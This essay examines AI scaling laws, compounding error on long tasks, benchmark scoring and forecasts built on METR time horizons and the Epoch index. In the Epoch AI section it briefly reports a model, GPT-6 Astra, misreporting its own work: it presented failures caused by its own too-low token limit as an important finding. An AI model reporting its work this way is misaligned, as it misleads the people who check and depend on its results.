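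Schaeffer and colleagues have a good explanation of why many jumps look sudden, but strict scoring often measures what matters in practice. A 1,000-token program with one wrong token may not run at all, so usefulness can jump even when the underlying improvement is gradual. Their result is still useful to developers, who have a chance of seeing an ability coming if they measure partial success, although they may not be able to say when it will arrive.

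### Small gains on long tasks

The same arithmetic provides a strong reply to people who infer from diminishing returns that bigger models aren't worth building. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps, where each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single error ruins the whole. The chance of surviving *H* steps is *p*^*H*. Setting this to one half gives

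*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 69 steps without an error in half of its runs, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps. This improvement adds less than one percentage point to its score on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the tasks the model can complete half the time ten times longer. At high accuracies, *H*, the number of steps completed without an error in half of runs, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles *H*.

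Suppose a developer wants the length of task its models can complete half the time to double with every new model, from one step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Someone who watched only the single-step score would see gains of 21, 13, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points and think progress was ending.

Under the formula, users who need high reliability can only count on shorter tasks. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a user who wants 99 runs in 100 to succeed is limited to about ten steps.

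By itself, it also can't explain how the loss curves led to the progress people have observed. Suppose the error rate per step falls in proportion to the avoidable part of the loss. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, halving that part takes about 90 times the compute. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so the length of feasible tasks would double about every two years. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that time horizons on software tasks were doubling every seven months. The comparison is rough because METR measures human working time rather than steps. Still, it suggests that lower loss accounts for only about a third of that pace, and developers got the rest from methods that cut errors on such tasks faster than they cut loss.

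### When errors breed errors

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

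All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If their accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, they should have still had the correct total after 69 turns in about half of their runs. But even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, lost the correct total within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the gains from size showed no sign of diminishing, though the researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. Taking a majority vote over several runs of a model didn't reproduce the advantage of size.

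The models failed sooner than the formula predicts because their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This decline was partly due to the growing length of the conversation. To test whether earlier mistakes also mattered, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they added, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long conversations well when the history was correct, but they too did worse when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a history full of errors with more errors.

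Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 added up 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 added up 432, both with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, these lengths correspond to accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95% per step, a difference that a benchmark of single additions would be unlikely to detect.

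A second assumption, that one error ruins the whole task, makes the formula too pessimistic for many real tasks. A programmer's agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it. If an agent gets 99% of steps right but repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm, it can go 693 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%, the same as an agent that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. How many errors an agent can repair depends on the task, since some can't be detected until much later and others can't be undone. Sinha and colleagues' measure gives no credit for recovery, so their experiments can't show how much it helps.

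Long tasks also contain steps of very different difficulty. Suppose a project has 100 routine steps and one hard step that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts. Raising its accuracy on the routine steps from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing the project from 0.04% to 0.09%. Compounding explains why a small gain in reliability can let a model complete much longer tasks made up of steps it already knows how to do, but it gives no reason to expect the hard step to become easy. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

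### Can anyone predict a task score?

For the average of many tasks, sometimes quite well. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first predicted a model's loss from its size and training text, and then converted the loss *L* into an average error rate on 17 tasks:

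error = ε − *k*·e^(−γ*L*)

The constants ε, *k* and γ come from smaller models. In this formula, each equal drop in loss lowers the task error by more than the last, which partly offsets the rising amount of compute needed to lower the loss. Experiments that took a twentieth of the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter model were enough to predict its average error to within one percentage point.

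However, Gadre and colleagues picked tasks on which a model with only 154 million parameters already beat chance by at least ten points, which excluded the tasks on which an ability had yet to appear. They also acknowledge that performance on individual tasks was much harder to predict than the average.

Lourie and colleagues examined individual tasks in 2025 and found that as few as 39% of them scaled reliably. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 paper with the same first author, repeats that figure and lists how the other tasks depart from reliable scaling. Some scores stay flat and then jump, some get worse as models grow, and some get worse before they get better. Better scoring rules remove only some of this irregularity. The paper also cites a finding that models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they learned from the same text, even if they differ in size and design.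 Loss is therefore a good guide to abilities for a developer who scales up a fixed recipe, but a much weaker one for an outsider who compares two companies' models trained on different text.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relates benchmark scores directly to pretraining compute, without using loss. It estimates how high a score the best developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, after all later training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues took about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested more than 2,000 others themselves, using six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid curve of score against the logarithm of compute, intended to lie above 98% of the models. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 83% for IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% for the hardest level of MATH,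 and 42% for GPQA.

To test whether the boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues sorted leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves to one period and checked them against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more of the newer models scored above it. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute.

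These error rates are less impressive than they sound, because they measure the share of models below the line, not the distance between predicted and actual scores. A curve drawn much too high would miss by only two percentage points, since no more than 100% of models can be below it. A second measure that accounts for distance also favours the sigmoid over the flat line, but only by about a fifth. The researchers also compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, and tested predictions only one quarter ahead. Their method is useful for estimating what developers will soon get from a familiar amount of compute. It hasn't been shown to work for a model ten times larger than any before it, which is the case that matters for the argument from scale. The boundary also kept moving on mathematics, where progress was fastest.

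### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

Even a correctly predicted score may be hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation could solve all 135 environments when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The highest score of any leading AI model was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By November, two models had passed 70% on the standard set-up.

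| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the developer's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | No figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | No figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | No figure |

The November scores come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

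Fable 5.2's score is more than 200 times Gemini's, but this does not mean it is 200 times as able. For each level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a good human player took by the number the model takes, and squares the result. A model that completed every level with five times as many actions as the human would score 4%, while one that needed only an eighth more would score 79%. The foundation planned to cut models off at about five times the human number, so the scores below 1% in March mean that those models rarely finished a level. The improvement since then is real and very large, but the scoring rule makes it look steeper than it is.

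The set-up matters as much as the rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published results for the newer model under both kinds of set-up. The standard one carried forward only the notes the model selected, while the adapted one preserved its reasoning and was cheaper to run.

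Astra's harness, the software that connected the model to the ARC-AGI-3 test, contained no solutions to the games. The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, on a report by Constantin (2026) in The Next Web, therefore goes too far. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software built to beat the benchmark. This matters because software built for one test can be useless elsewhere. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

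There is also some evidence of training towards the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but scored below its predecessor when a game combined its rules in a less familiar way. This is consistent with training on similar puzzles but doesn't prove it, and ARC Prize credits the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning.

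### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI gave models work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by hand. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every output would have gone back for revision if an employee had handed it in.

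For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person checking the work would have to notice the mistake, understand its cause and repeat the experiment, which may take longer than running it properly in the first place.

In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on Epoch's own work and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task. Models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor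 at analysing a data centre.

Work like this is all-or-nothing, like the ten-token answer. If a task had ten requirements, each met independently 65% of the time, only about 1% of outputs would meet all ten. At 82% the figure would be 14%, and at 99% it would be 90%. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean automation is 65% complete. The remaining requirements may be the difficult ones.

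The lack of any success is also partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Designers of hard benchmarks choose tasks in a similar way. The best model scores only 12% on GDPx, a new test covering fields from chip design to law, and Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present that score as proof that the test is hard enough for leading models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 began below 1%, but those scores turned out to be a poor guide to how long the benchmark would last.

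## Extending capability trends into the future

Scores on benchmarks like ARC-AGI-3 can't go above 100%, so forecasters who want a trend they can extend for years prefer measures without a top score. The two most widely used are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. Both have risen steadily, but that doesn't show how much longer they will keep rising.

### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI builds its index by jointly estimating the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. This lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI tracks frontier models on an internal version of the index, and iXBT's *OpenAI's agents already complete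 46% of short research tasks* (2026, in Russian) gives the rate of increase on that version as 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

This is an example of the per-year claim. The index rises steadily despite poor returns because developers keep multiplying their inputs. Epoch's estimates, quoted earlier in the discussion of Bio Anchors, imply that training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year.

| Year | Points gained since the start | Training compute | Compute added that year |
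| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 14 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 28 | 13 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 42 | 47 | 34 |
| 4 | 56 | 168 | 121 |

The fourth year's 14 points take 47 times as much additional compute as the first year's.

Better algorithms also contribute. If they make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows almost elevenfold a year once larger training runs are included, and each tenfold increase adds about 14 points to the index. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs but kept improving their algorithms at the same rate, the index would rise by about 6.5 points a year. Even that may be too optimistic, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale.

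Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase, so linear growth on the index is exponential growth in the time horizon.

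Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of "better". For this reason, neither chart shows how fast AI is improving, and "a thousand times as able" has no clear meaning. A forecaster can still extend whichever line happens to be straight, but only to predict future scores.

### What has to keep growing

Training compute can't grow 3.6-fold a year for long. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. That is about 200 times Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos Preview. At 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach it in about four years, around 2030, so the estimate leaves room for the present pace until then. Four more years at that pace would require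 another 170-fold increase.

Improvements in chips slow the growth in cost. If chips do 40% more arithmetic per dollar and per watt each year, the money and power needed for the largest run must grow about 2.6-fold a year. If the largest run costs $1 billion and draws 100 megawatts, the largest run four years later would cost $44 billion and draw 4.4 gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. Two years after that, the figures would be $290 billion and 29 gigawatts, which is close to Britain's average electricity demand. The starting figures are illustrative, but making them ten times lower would delay these results by only two and a half years.

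Training text also has to grow, though more slowly than compute. If developers increase parameters and text by the same factor, 200 times the compute requires 14 times the text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was around 300 trillion tokens, 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3. Developers who train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends will use up this stock sooner.

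They can then go through the same text several times. The Chinchilla formula can't describe this, because it doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, replace its two terms for avoidable error with three:

*h* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*T*^β + *cN*^γ/*D*^δ

*N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats, and *D* is the number of different tokens. The loss rises with *h*, from the floor when *h* is zero up to the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first term represents the effect of having too few parameters, and the second represents the effect of too little training. The third represents overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Extra passes over the same text shrink only the second term. Adding parameters shrinks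 the first term but increases the third, so with a fixed amount of text, enlarging the model beyond a certain size makes it worse, however much compute the developer has. In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, adding parameters never increases the loss.

Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests of extrapolation to more compute or more data. Their own language experiment used very simple stories, so it can't show where the limit is for a leading model. The formula suggests that a shortage of text makes progress steadily more expensive instead of stopping it at once. Developers can also get around the limit by finding other kinds of data, as they did with reinforcement learning, where models produce much of their own training text.

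### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and it has become the most quoted evidence that AI progress is exponential. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the *AI 2027* team called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

The original suite had 170 tasks. Some were small software chores, others were problems in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the hardest were research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, with extra pay for speed or success, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the professionals could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running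 out of time after eight hours.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is 50%, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

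The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an AI takes, since models usually finish several times faster. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a model doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes in its first evaluation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

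GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Between the two releases, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. In January 2026, METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6× | 13× |
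| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9× | 48× |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17× | about 300× |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of row. The best model in that release, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Projecting that horizon two years ahead gives 70 hours with the first row, 250 with the second and about 1,600 with the third, a range of two weeks to nine months of full-time work.

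Part of the faster pace comes from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. But the old tasks also showed an acceleration, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

### Where the measurements run out

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the others. No task takes longer than 30 hours, and METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

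The best models are now close to that limit, and their results depend heavily on the analysis. METR showed this in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The horizon fell because METR fits each model with a single slope. A few careless failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about seven hours.

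The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. However, if METR tended to recruit stronger people for its harder tasks, that would affect it, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

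Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 26 models without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was. But this doesn't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, when the horizon rose from one hour to 12, doubling roughly every 100 days.

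A bigger limitation for the argument from scale is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

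*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports success rates for AI agents used by OpenAI's own researchers. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these figures into METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the time horizon on real work.

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
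| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Each month's curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range those points cover. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Still, Naam reaches a similar result from fuller data. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and calculates that extrapolations from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times too high.

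The effect of this gap on forecast dates depends on whether the gap is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, real work would lag the benchmark by about 22 months, and adding that delay would correct the forecast. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam finds it does, no fixed delay will correct the forecast, and dates based on the benchmark will be increasingly misleading for work that has to be reliable.

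### A ceiling that lasted two weeks

No quantity grows exponentially forever, so a common objection to METR's trend is that it must be the early part of a sigmoid. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to show that the trend already looked sigmoidal. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was on 6 June 2025.

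A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the fit implied a ceiling of somewhere between three and four and a half hours. The preprint is dated 4 February 2026, but the fit left out Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes in December, already above that range. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours. Even the seven-hour estimate without public tasks is far above the curve.

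The curve went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. With horizons measured in minutes, a curve that gives GPT-2 ten minutes instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 300 but adds only about 100 to the total squared error. Missing a two-hour model by half an hour adds 900. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined nearly the whole shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues report that the sigmoid had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error.

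Using logarithms wouldn't have revealed the ceiling either. The first column of the table below shows an exponential trend in hours, and the others show sigmoids that start out almost identical to it.

| Exponential | Ceiling of 20 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 8.9 | 14 | 16 |
| 64 | 15 | 39 | 60 |
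| 256 | 19 | 72 | 204 |

When the exponential reaches four hours, the sigmoids with ceilings of 20 and 1,000 hours differ by less than 20%. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. A sigmoid falls to half the exponential only when the exponential reaches the sigmoid's ceiling, so we can't locate the ceiling from measurements this noisy until the trend is close to it. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a sigmoid, noting that small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings.

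The data up to 2025 couldn't establish a ceiling of four hours, and today's data can't rule out a ceiling of 100 hours. Determining whether the trend will level off requires evidence about what produces it.

### Technologies stacked on one another

Ge and colleagues' second model, which describes what produces the trend, deserves more attention than their first. It treats ability as a product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers have added since 2024, each following its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

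They prove a more general result about such products. Suppose five technologies each follow a sigmoid, with their inflections spaced at equal intervals. A sigmoid grows exponentially long before its inflection and is flat long after it. While all five are still growing, the logarithm of their product rises at five times the rate of a single one. After the first matures, it rises at about four times that rate, then three, and so on until growth stops. On a noisy chart, this gradual slowdown can easily be mistaken for exponential growth. The growth rate holds steady only if a new technology arrives each time an old one matures.

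That fits much of the history described so far. OpenAI got disappointing gains from a larger model, GPT-4.5, just as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning began to produce large ones. On this view, extending METR's line assumes that researchers will keep finding methods as productive as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether that will happen.

Opus 4.6 is consistent with this second model, whose projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. In the model, reasoning was at its halfway point in June, which left room for only about one more doubling. METR found in November that some abilities were still improving exponentially, which is evidence against such an early plateau, at least in software. Greenblatt also suspects that better pretraining was a major cause of Claude Mythos Preview's jump, which is a reason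 to doubt that base models had stopped improving in 2024.

### Seven years so far

Scott Alexander ridicules the February forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He ranks it first among three forecasts that predicted too early that a trend would level off. In the other two, the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise, and the *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off. Both trends continued. Alexander concludes that every exponential ends eventually, but not necessarily when someone decides to analyse it.

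Three chosen examples can't show how often trends continue, and Alexander gives a fourth in which the trend stopped. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Alexander accepts that the best forecasts come from understanding the process. His main argument is about what to assume without that understanding, and there he uses Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has.

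The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted *T* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is

*P* = *s* / (*T* + *s*)

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. If it ends within the next two years, its total life will be less than nine years, and we are observing it in the last two ninths of that life. A random observer has a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of observing a trend that late. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula gives extremely long lives a substantial chance.

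The result depends on when the trend began.

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, early 2024 | 2.4 years | 45% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |

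These rows describe different trends. AI progress of some kind has continued since at least 2012, and the first row gives little reason to expect it to stop. But a forecast that a model will complete month-long projects by a certain date usually relies on the recent, faster pace, which the rule gives about even odds of changing within two years. The 22% is based on the age of the longer trend, so it doesn't support extending the line from 2024.

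The rule concerns how long a trend will keep its present shape, so a change could be a speedup as well as a slowdown. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the company's own trend got steeper in late 2025. The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random time is also doubtful, because people pay most attention to trends when something dramatic is happening. We also have some information that isn't included in the rule. If estimates of chips and electricity leave room for about four more years of growth in compute, a forecaster should expect less change before 2030 than the rule implies, and more afterwards.

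Alexander says that anyone who claims AI will never reach some frightening level should either present a model of the process or accept Lindy's law. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who claims AI will reach that level by 2028.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario with a model forecasting when a company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extended METR's trend at 80% reliability, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version, the doubling time stays constant before any speed-up from AI research. In another, to which they gave about equal weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

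A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, pointed out in June 2025 that the horizon in the second version becomes infinite before the end of the decade. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on), so an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
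| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | 45 months |

The first two targets are the ones the two forecasters chose for a superhuman coder. They differ by a factor of 80, yet in the last column this changes the date by only eight months. The starting point also matters little. If models in 2025 had had a horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes, they would have reached the first target only ten months later. The date depends almost entirely on the curve's shape, and titotal argued that the forecasters had given little reason for their choice of curve. He also showed that other curves fit the past data about as well and give dates for a superhuman coder that range from less than a year away to never.

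In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agree that one can fit many lines to the data. They also admit several errors, including a bug in how they calculated the speed-up from AI research. Fixing the mistakes titotal found would delay the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Those fixes, along with corrections from another critic and a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median of one forecaster, Eli Lifland, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

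They still defend the accelerating curve, and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time can never produce. They also argue that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year projects takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, because long projects depend on the same abilities to plan, notice mistakes and revise.

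The first argument shows at most that the curve must eventually bend upwards, which could happen far beyond any task METR has measured. The second is plausible, but the data don't yet support it. Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time has added about as much difficulty as the last.

The *AI 2027* forecast has held up better than its derivation. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that a graph published with *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Greenblatt, who had thought an even faster jump possible, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in April 2026, a few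 months behind the graph. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that by November, Kokotajlo expected the runaway acceleration of AI research to come "in 2027 after all".

The graph was a rough illustration rather than the model's output, and a steady exponential with a short doubling time would have been about as accurate over one year. Its near success is therefore weak evidence for the accelerating curve. It is stronger evidence against confident predictions that the trend was about to flatten.

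### How errors grow with distance

A forecaster can test a method by hindcasting, which means using it to make forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). From various past dates, they extended the trend in each technology's cost using only the data available by then.

In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by a certain amount each year on average, plus or minus a random shock that permanently shifts the level. If shocks in different years are independent and have a standard deviation of *K*, a forecast *τ* years ahead from *m* years of data has a typical error of

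*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true average rate, since the past data also contain shocks. The table gives the typical error in multiples of *K*.

| Years ahead | Two years of data | Six years of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.2 |

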